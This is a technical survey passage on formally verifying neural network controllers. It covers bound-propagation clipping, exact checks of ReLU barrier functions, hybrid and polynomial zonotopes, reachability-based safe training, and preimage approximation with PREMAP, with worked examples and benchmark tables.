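The piece from 0.7 to 0.9 in the example shows how branch and bound can waste work. Half of it lies outside the level set and needs no further checking, but an ordinary verifier keeps the whole piece until it happens to cut in the right place. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the linear bounds that the verifier has already computed to remove the finished part.

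The tangent to x² at 0.8 gives x² ≥ 1.6x − 0.64. This bound is at least 0.64 for every x from 0.8 upwards, so the verifier can discard that part of the box. In higher dimensions, a linear bound like this cuts the box along a slanted plane. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains the remaining part. Complete clipping keeps the slanted cut and uses it to tighten the bounds on the network's hidden units.

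Complete clipping would normally require a linear program for each unit. With a single cut, however, the verifier only has to choose one number, which it can find exactly by sorting a list. With several cuts, it adjusts one number at a time. Zhou and colleagues report that one round of these adjustments took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear-programming solver that they stopped after ten iterations. The two methods gave similarly accurate bounds.

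They tested clipping on a contest benchmark of Lyapunov conditions. All versions of α,β-CROWN proved the same 40 queries, while PyRAT proved 15.

| Method | Subproblems | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 million | 115 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 million | 99 s |
| Relaxed clipping, after each split | 66.4 million | 98 s |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million | 84 s |

In the 2025 contest report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team writes that clipping can reduce problem size and total running time by over 50% on neural Lyapunov functions. On this benchmark, complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems but cut the running time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took about twenty times as long.

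The claim fits the harder tasks better. Zhou and colleagues also tested two quadrotor problems that α,β-CROWN without clipping had not finished after three days. Complete clipping solved them in 22 and 29 hours, which is at least 70% and 60% less time. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours on the first problem and ran out of time on the second. The team that develops α,β-CROWN ran these tests, although the tool's contest results are independent.

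### Checking only the boundary

If the goal is only to keep a system safe, not to bring it to a target, the proof can ignore the inside of the region. A barrier function b is positive inside the region and zero on its boundary, and the region must lie within the safe set. In continuous time, the system cannot leave the region without crossing the boundary, so the proof only has to cover the boundary, which has one dimension fewer than the region. It must show that at every boundary state, some permitted control action stops the system from moving outwards.

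*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact method for checking this condition when b is a ReLU network. The boundary then consists of flat pieces, one for each pattern of active units that occurs on it. On each piece, b has a constant slope, so the only curved terms come from the equations of motion and the original safety rule.

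The corners between pieces need separate checks. In the example that Zhang and colleagues give, the safe set is a disc of radius 3, and the region inside it is the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1. The system moves according to

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u  and  ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

where the dots denote rates of change and the controller can choose any u. On each of the four sides, a strong enough horizontal push keeps the system inside. At the top corner (0, 1), however, the side on the right requires u ≤ −5 and the side on the left requires u ≥ 5. No single action satisfies both, and the system leaves the diamond upwards. A verifier that checked only the sides would wrongly accept this region.

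The method first divides the state space into small cubes and keeps the cubes where b might be zero. Within each cube, it lists the possible patterns of active units and uses linear programs to discard those that don't occur on the boundary. It then solves a nonlinear problem for each remaining piece and each place where pieces meet. This resembles Mosaic's exact check. If the equations of motion are linear and the control action is unlimited, the check on a single piece becomes a linear program.

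The result applies to any controller that satisfies the barrier condition. In one test, dReal rejected a barrier function for a drone avoiding a tree because the drone's usual controller steered outwards at one point on the boundary. Zhang and colleagues accepted the function because a safe action existed at that point. A filter can keep the usual controller and change its action only where necessary.

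The method handled networks on which the general solvers dReal and Z3 timed out, but finding the boundary pieces was slow. For the drone, a network with two layers of 64 units had 6,545 of them. The proof took 3.3 hours, of which the nonlinear checks took 18 seconds.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, replaced the search through cubes with a walk along the boundary. They draw a line from a safe starting state to an unsafe state. Since b changes sign along the line, the line must cross the boundary. Starting from the piece that contains the crossing point, the method switches one unit at a time on or off and uses linear programs to check whether the result is a neighbouring piece of the boundary. It repeats this until it finds no new pieces. Sufficient conditions that are quick to check settle most pieces, and the exact check runs only on the rest.

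| System | Variables | Hidden layers × units | Boundary pieces | 2023 method | SEEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial test system | 2 | 2 × 512 | 15 | 631 s | 3.3 s |
| Drone and tree | 3 | 1 × 128 | 5,778 | 207 s | 20.6 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 4 × 8 | 4,918 | 299 s | 60 s |
| Eight-variable test system | 8 | 4 × 16 | 3,984 | over 3 h | 22.4 s |

On the three systems where dReal and Z3 could run, neither finished within three hours. They could not run on the spacecraft because they need an explicit formula for the controller, and the barrier function determines that controller's actions.

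SEEV also adds a training penalty that encourages nearby boundary states to share the same pattern of active units, so that the boundary has fewer pieces. For the spacecraft, this reduced the number of pieces from more than 6,000 to 627 without shrinking the part of the safe set that the region covered. For a network with two layers of 16 units, there were too many pieces for verification to finish without the penalty, and still 13,930 with the strongest penalty tested.

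These exact checks depend on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. Zhang and colleagues describe exact verification for other activation functions as an open problem. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) continues the exact approach with an algorithm that can prove a barrier function valid or find a violation.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) instead applies the kind of relaxation used in α,β-CROWN to both the network and the equations of motion. This approach also works for curved activation functions. The paper reports that it outperforms SMT-based tools and can verify much larger networks.

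## Computing with non-convex sets around obstacles

SEEV follows a boundary one flat piece at a time, and Mosaic passes its verifier one convex region at a time. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of pieces, which can be very large when the set is the free space around obstacles such as the ten rectangles in the first section. Some researchers avoid listing the pieces by computing with sets that can be non-convex.

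### Polytopes with switches

Bird, Pangborn and colleagues extended the zonotope, the image of a box under a linear map, to the hybrid zonotope by adding on/off variables and linear equations. A hybrid zonotope contains every point

x = c + Gz + Hs  with  Az + Bs = b,

where each entry of z lies between −1 and 1, and each entry of s, a switch, is either −1 or 1. The vectors c and b and the matrices G, H, A and B are fixed. For any one setting of the switches, the remaining points form a polytope. With m switches, the whole set is therefore a union of up to 2ᵐ polytopes, as *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) explains. These polytopes can be disconnected, according to *Hybrid Zonotope Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2024).

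Take an L-shaped floor made of two overlapping arms. One arm covers 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and the other covers 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2. One switch is enough to describe it:

x₁ = 1 + z₁  and  x₂ = 1 + z₂

z₁ + z₃ = (s − 1)/2  and  z₂ + z₄ = −(s + 1)/2

The variables z₃ and z₄ are only slack variables. If s = 1, the first equation allows any z₁ from −1 to 1, because z₃ can cancel z₁. The second requires z₂ + z₄ = −1, and since z₄ cannot go below −1, z₂ cannot exceed 0. This gives the horizontal arm, and s = −1 gives the vertical one.

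For the ten rectangles, two switches per obstacle can select one of its four sides, so 20 switches replace the list of over a million alternatives. The switches have just as many possible settings, but a mixed-integer solver can often rule out many of them at once. The PyRAT paper describes this approach as transferring the complexity to the solver.

The solver's speed depends partly on how the user writes the set. Solvers start by letting each switch take any value between −1 and 1, which turns the set into a larger convex one. With d = (s + 1)/2, the equations for the L amount to x₁ ≤ 1 + d and x₂ ≤ 2 − d. Letting d take any value from 0 to 1 enlarges the L to its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Within the same 2-by-2 square, the limits x₁ ≤ 1 + 5d and x₂ ≤ 6 − 5d describe the same L, but letting d vary in the same way gives the whole square.

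*Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (Glunt, Robbins and colleagues, 2025) studies descriptions of the first kind, called sharp. Sharpness helps mixed-integer algorithms converge faster. The paper gives set operations that preserve sharpness and a procedure for converting a set that lacks it.

### Passing the set through a network

*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) showed that these sets can represent a ReLU network's input-output behavior exactly. The graph of a ReLU consists of two straight segments, one flat and one sloping, so a single binary switch can select between them. The method combines the input set with one such graph for every unit, then adds equations that set each unit's input to its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Each unit adds four continuous variables, one switch and three equations, so the size of the description grows linearly with the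 number of units.

Suppose the L is the input set for the two-unit network from the first section. Where x₁ is at least x₂, the network doubles both coordinates. Elsewhere in the L, the second unit is off and both outputs equal x₁ + x₂. The image is a trapezoid with corners (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 2) and (2, 2), plus a line segment from (2, 2) to (3, 3).

Suppose the outputs must stay out of a small box, with y₁ between 3.1 and 3.3 and y₂ between 2.3 and 2.5. The box lies above the trapezoid and to the right of the line, so the network is safe. But the box lies inside the convex hull of the image, so any method that encloses the whole image in one convex set would report a possible violation.

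With hybrid zonotopes, the query becomes a mixed-integer problem of finding values for the variables that describe a point in both the image and the box. In this example, the image has 12 continuous variables and three binary variables. None of the eight combinations of binary values gives a solution, which proves the network safe. If there were a solution, its values would also identify the input that leads to the unsafe output. The unsafe region can be a hybrid zonotope too, in which case its binary variables are added to the same problem.

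The resulting problem closely resembles the mixed-integer encoding in the first section, with the advantage that the output set has the same form as the input set, so the output of one step can serve as the input of the next. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) uses this to check whether a controlled system ever enters an unsafe region. But each step adds one switch per unit, so a 100-unit controller adds 2,000 switches over 20 steps. The paper therefore also proposes heuristics for simplifying the sets.

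### Training a network out of an unsafe region

If the check finds an overlap, the network has to be changed. Teuber and colleagues retrained theirs from states where it had acted unsafely, and Mandal and colleagues added states near each counterexample to the training data. In *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, Chung and Kousik (2025) object that correcting individual points can cause violations at others and keep training from converging. Their method computes the training signal from the whole image.

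The signal measures how far the input set would have to shrink before its image only just touched the unsafe region. To scale the set, Chung and Kousik replace the limit of 1 on some of its continuous variables with a number r. They then look for the smallest r, called r*, at which the image still meets the unsafe region. If r* is greater than 1, the original image does not touch the unsafe region. The training loss is 1 − r*.

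For example, let the network be y = max(0, wx), with x between −1 and 1 and w = 2, and let outputs of 1.5 or more be unsafe. The highest output is 2. Shrinking the inputs to 75% of their range brings it down to 1.5, so r* = 0.75 and the loss is 0.25. In general r* = 1.5/w, so lowering w reduces the loss, and the network becomes safe once w falls below 1.5.

In larger problems, a small change to the weights may leave the best mixed-integer solution unchanged, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Chung and Kousik therefore relax the integer variables and add logarithmic terms that smooth the resulting linear program. They can then differentiate its solution and update the weights by ordinary backpropagation.

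The relaxed problem is easier to satisfy, so it tends to underestimate r*. The relaxation can be very loose. In the scaling tests, the description of each unit covered inputs from −50 to 50, which let a relaxed unit output as much as 25 for an input of zero. Chung and Kousik therefore run the exact mixed-integer check every five iterations instead of waiting for the relaxed loss to prove safety, and they stop training when the check finds no overlap. Another sound verifier could replace this check.

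The scaling tests started from networks that approximated a simple curved function of two inputs. The input set was a square and the unsafe region a box, because the earlier method used for comparison could handle only convex sets (Chung, Dai and colleagues, 2021, *Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis*).

| Hidden units | Total time | One update | One exact check | 2021 method, total |
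|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 s | 0.003 s | 0.004 s | 3.7 s |
| 20 | 0.11 s | 0.011 s | 0.007 s | 1,598 s |
| 30 | 0.11 s | 0.025 s | 0.008 s | timed out |
| 120 | 11.0 s | 1.2 s | 0.10 s | – |
| 240 | 47.9 s | 11.9 s | 0.32 s | – |
| 240, in three layers | 48.7 s | 11.8 s | 1.4 s | – |

The new method moved every image out of the box. On the larger networks, the gradient took most of the time, because computing it requires inverting matrices whose size grows with the network. Doubling the network from 120 to 240 units made an update about ten times slower. The exact checks were faster than the gradient, despite their exponential worst case. Chung and Kousik ran each test only once. The loss had no term for accuracy, so the times don't measure how well the networks still approximated the original function.

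Unlike the square and the box in these tests, non-convex sets need switches of their own. In the worst case, each added switch doubles the time the exact check takes.

### An invariant region and a drifting car

Chung and Kousik also applied the method to control, this time with a non-convex set. In the first example, a controller with three hidden units sets the acceleration of an object moving along a line. The aim is to make the set of positions and velocities invariant, so the unsafe region is everything outside the set but inside a large bounding box. This region needs 22 switches, and training took 625 iterations and 12.6 seconds.

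The set and the unsafe region share a boundary, so a next state on this boundary would count as a violation. Chung and Kousik suggest shrinking the unsafe region by a small margin to avoid this. But a check against the smaller region proves only that the next state lies within that margin of the set, and the system could drift further from the set over many steps.

The example also depended on careful choices of set, scaling and training settings. The set was a union of two convex regions, each of which a controller could make invariant separately. Scaling nine of the set's variables instead of five would have left it empty for every r below 1 and made the training signal useless. With a higher learning rate or a simpler optimiser, training did not reach a safe controller.

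In the second example, a car drifts sideways into a parking space between obstacles. The method had no formula for this motion, so Chung and Kousik trained one network to predict the car's path from the parameters of a manoeuvre. A second network, with 20 hidden units, selects those parameters from the starting position. Time is an extra variable in the reachable set, so one check covers the whole manoeuvre. The unsafe region consists of the obstacles at all times and everything outside the goal at the end.

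The initial plan hit the obstacles. After 80 iterations and 13.7 seconds, the exact check found no collision from any permitted starting position. Chung and Kousik had enlarged the obstacles to allow for errors in the predicted path, but they estimated the largest error by sampling. The guarantee therefore holds for the car only if the true error never exceeds that estimate.

They also treated the car's body as a circle and replaced it with a surrounding polygon, because hybrid zonotopes have flat sides. A curved obstacle must be replaced in the same way, which introduces the same errors as the docking polygons. For a round obstacle, extra sides add equations but no switches, since the inside of the polygon is convex. If the unsafe region is the outside of a circle, as with a speed limit, switches have to select among the sides.

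Chung and Kousik list four limitations: sensitivity to settings, slow matrix inversions, restriction to fully connected ReLU networks, and the inability to tell whether a safe network exists. If none exists, training continues without success. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, have since used these sets on convolutional networks, but to compute reachable sets rather than to train the networks.

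### Curved sets that are hard to compare

A polynomial zonotope can have curved sides. It allows its variables to appear in powers and products, so it is the image of a box under a polynomial map. For the cruise-control example, the formulas

v = 50 + 50α  and  d = 22.5 + 25α + 12.5α² + 10β,

with α and β between −1 and 1, describe exactly the states whose gap exceeds the braking distance by 0 to 20. This set is a curved, non-convex band along the braking parabola.

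*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) passes polynomial zonotopes through networks by fitting a quadratic to each unit and adding an interval for the error. For a ReLU whose input z lies between −2 and 2, the quadratic (z + 2)²/8 is never below the true output and exceeds it by at most 0.5. A zonotope around the same ReLU lies between the lines z/2 and z/2 + 1, a band twice as high. The method over-approximates the output, whereas a hybrid zonotope would be exact, but it also works for sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent units.

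Curved sets are used mainly in closed-loop verification, where they can follow both the network and the system's motion. On a benchmark with a wheeled vehicle and a 500-unit controller, the method took 3 seconds, compared with 93 for JuliaReach and 526 for Sherlock. Kochdumper and colleagues took the other tools' times from earlier publications, so hardware differences may explain part of the gap. The method failed on one benchmark that the tool POLAR verified in 3 seconds. The method is part of CORA, one of the closed-loop tools that reached no conclusion on Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control problem.

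Checking whether a polynomial zonotope overlaps an unsafe region is harder than computing the zonotope. For an ordinary zonotope and a half-space, a short formula gives the exact answer. *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes* (2023) proves that the same check is NP-hard for polynomial zonotopes, even if the polynomials contain only products of two variables.

For example, the smallest gap in the cruise-control band is exactly zero, at α = β = −1, and a collision means a gap below zero, so no collision is possible. A standard way of bounding the gap treats α and α² as if they were independent. It combines α = −1 with α² = 0 and gives a minimum of −12.5, which wrongly suggests a collision. The usual remedy is to split the range of α, but the 2023 paper shows that the standard algorithm's error has no upper limit and can increase after a split. The paper also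 gives conditions under which repeated splitting converges to the true set.

### Working back from the unsafe outputs

Unlike the methods so far, which compute the outputs that a set of inputs can produce, preimage methods compute the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. If those outputs are unsafe, the result is the set of inputs on which the network fails, much like the list of regions that Mosaic produces. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) approximates this set with non-overlapping polytopes.

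PREMAP obtains the polytopes from bound propagation. Suppose the two-unit network takes inputs between −1 and 1, and outputs with y₁ ≥ 1.5 are unsafe. The first section derived the upper bound y₁ ≤ x₁ + 2, so an unsafe output requires x₁ ≥ −0.5. This over-approximation contains every unsafe input, along with many safe ones. Since a ReLU's output is never below its input, y₁ is at least 2x₁, so every input with x₁ ≥ 0.75 is unsafe. This under-approximation covers about 89% of the true unsafe area.

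PREMAP improves its approximations by splitting the inputs, as branch and bound does, and adjusting the slopes of its bounds. It is designed to reduce the difference in volume between the approximation and the true preimage, whereas an ordinary verifier looks only for the worst case. The user can stop it at any time and still have a valid approximation.

PREMAP's developers tested it on nine aircraft collision-avoidance networks from Julian and Kochenderfer. An exact method needed 131 polytopes and 6,363 seconds on average. PREMAP covered about 91% of the preimage with 15 polytopes in 10.8 seconds. Its over-approximation was a single polytope, about 4% larger than the true preimage, and took one second. The coverage figures come from sampling, but the containment is guaranteed.

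Hybrid zonotopes can also be used to compute backwards from a target set. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu showed how to find exactly which states reach the set in one step, provided the system's motion is linear and its controller is a ReLU network.

PREMAP requires the output set to be a polyhedron, which is an intersection of finitely many half-spaces and therefore convex. If the unsafe region is non-convex but has flat sides, the user can split it into convex pieces, run PREMAP on each, and combine the results. For a disc, the user first has to approximate it with a polygon, drawn around the disc to find every unsafe input or inside it to find only unsafe inputs.
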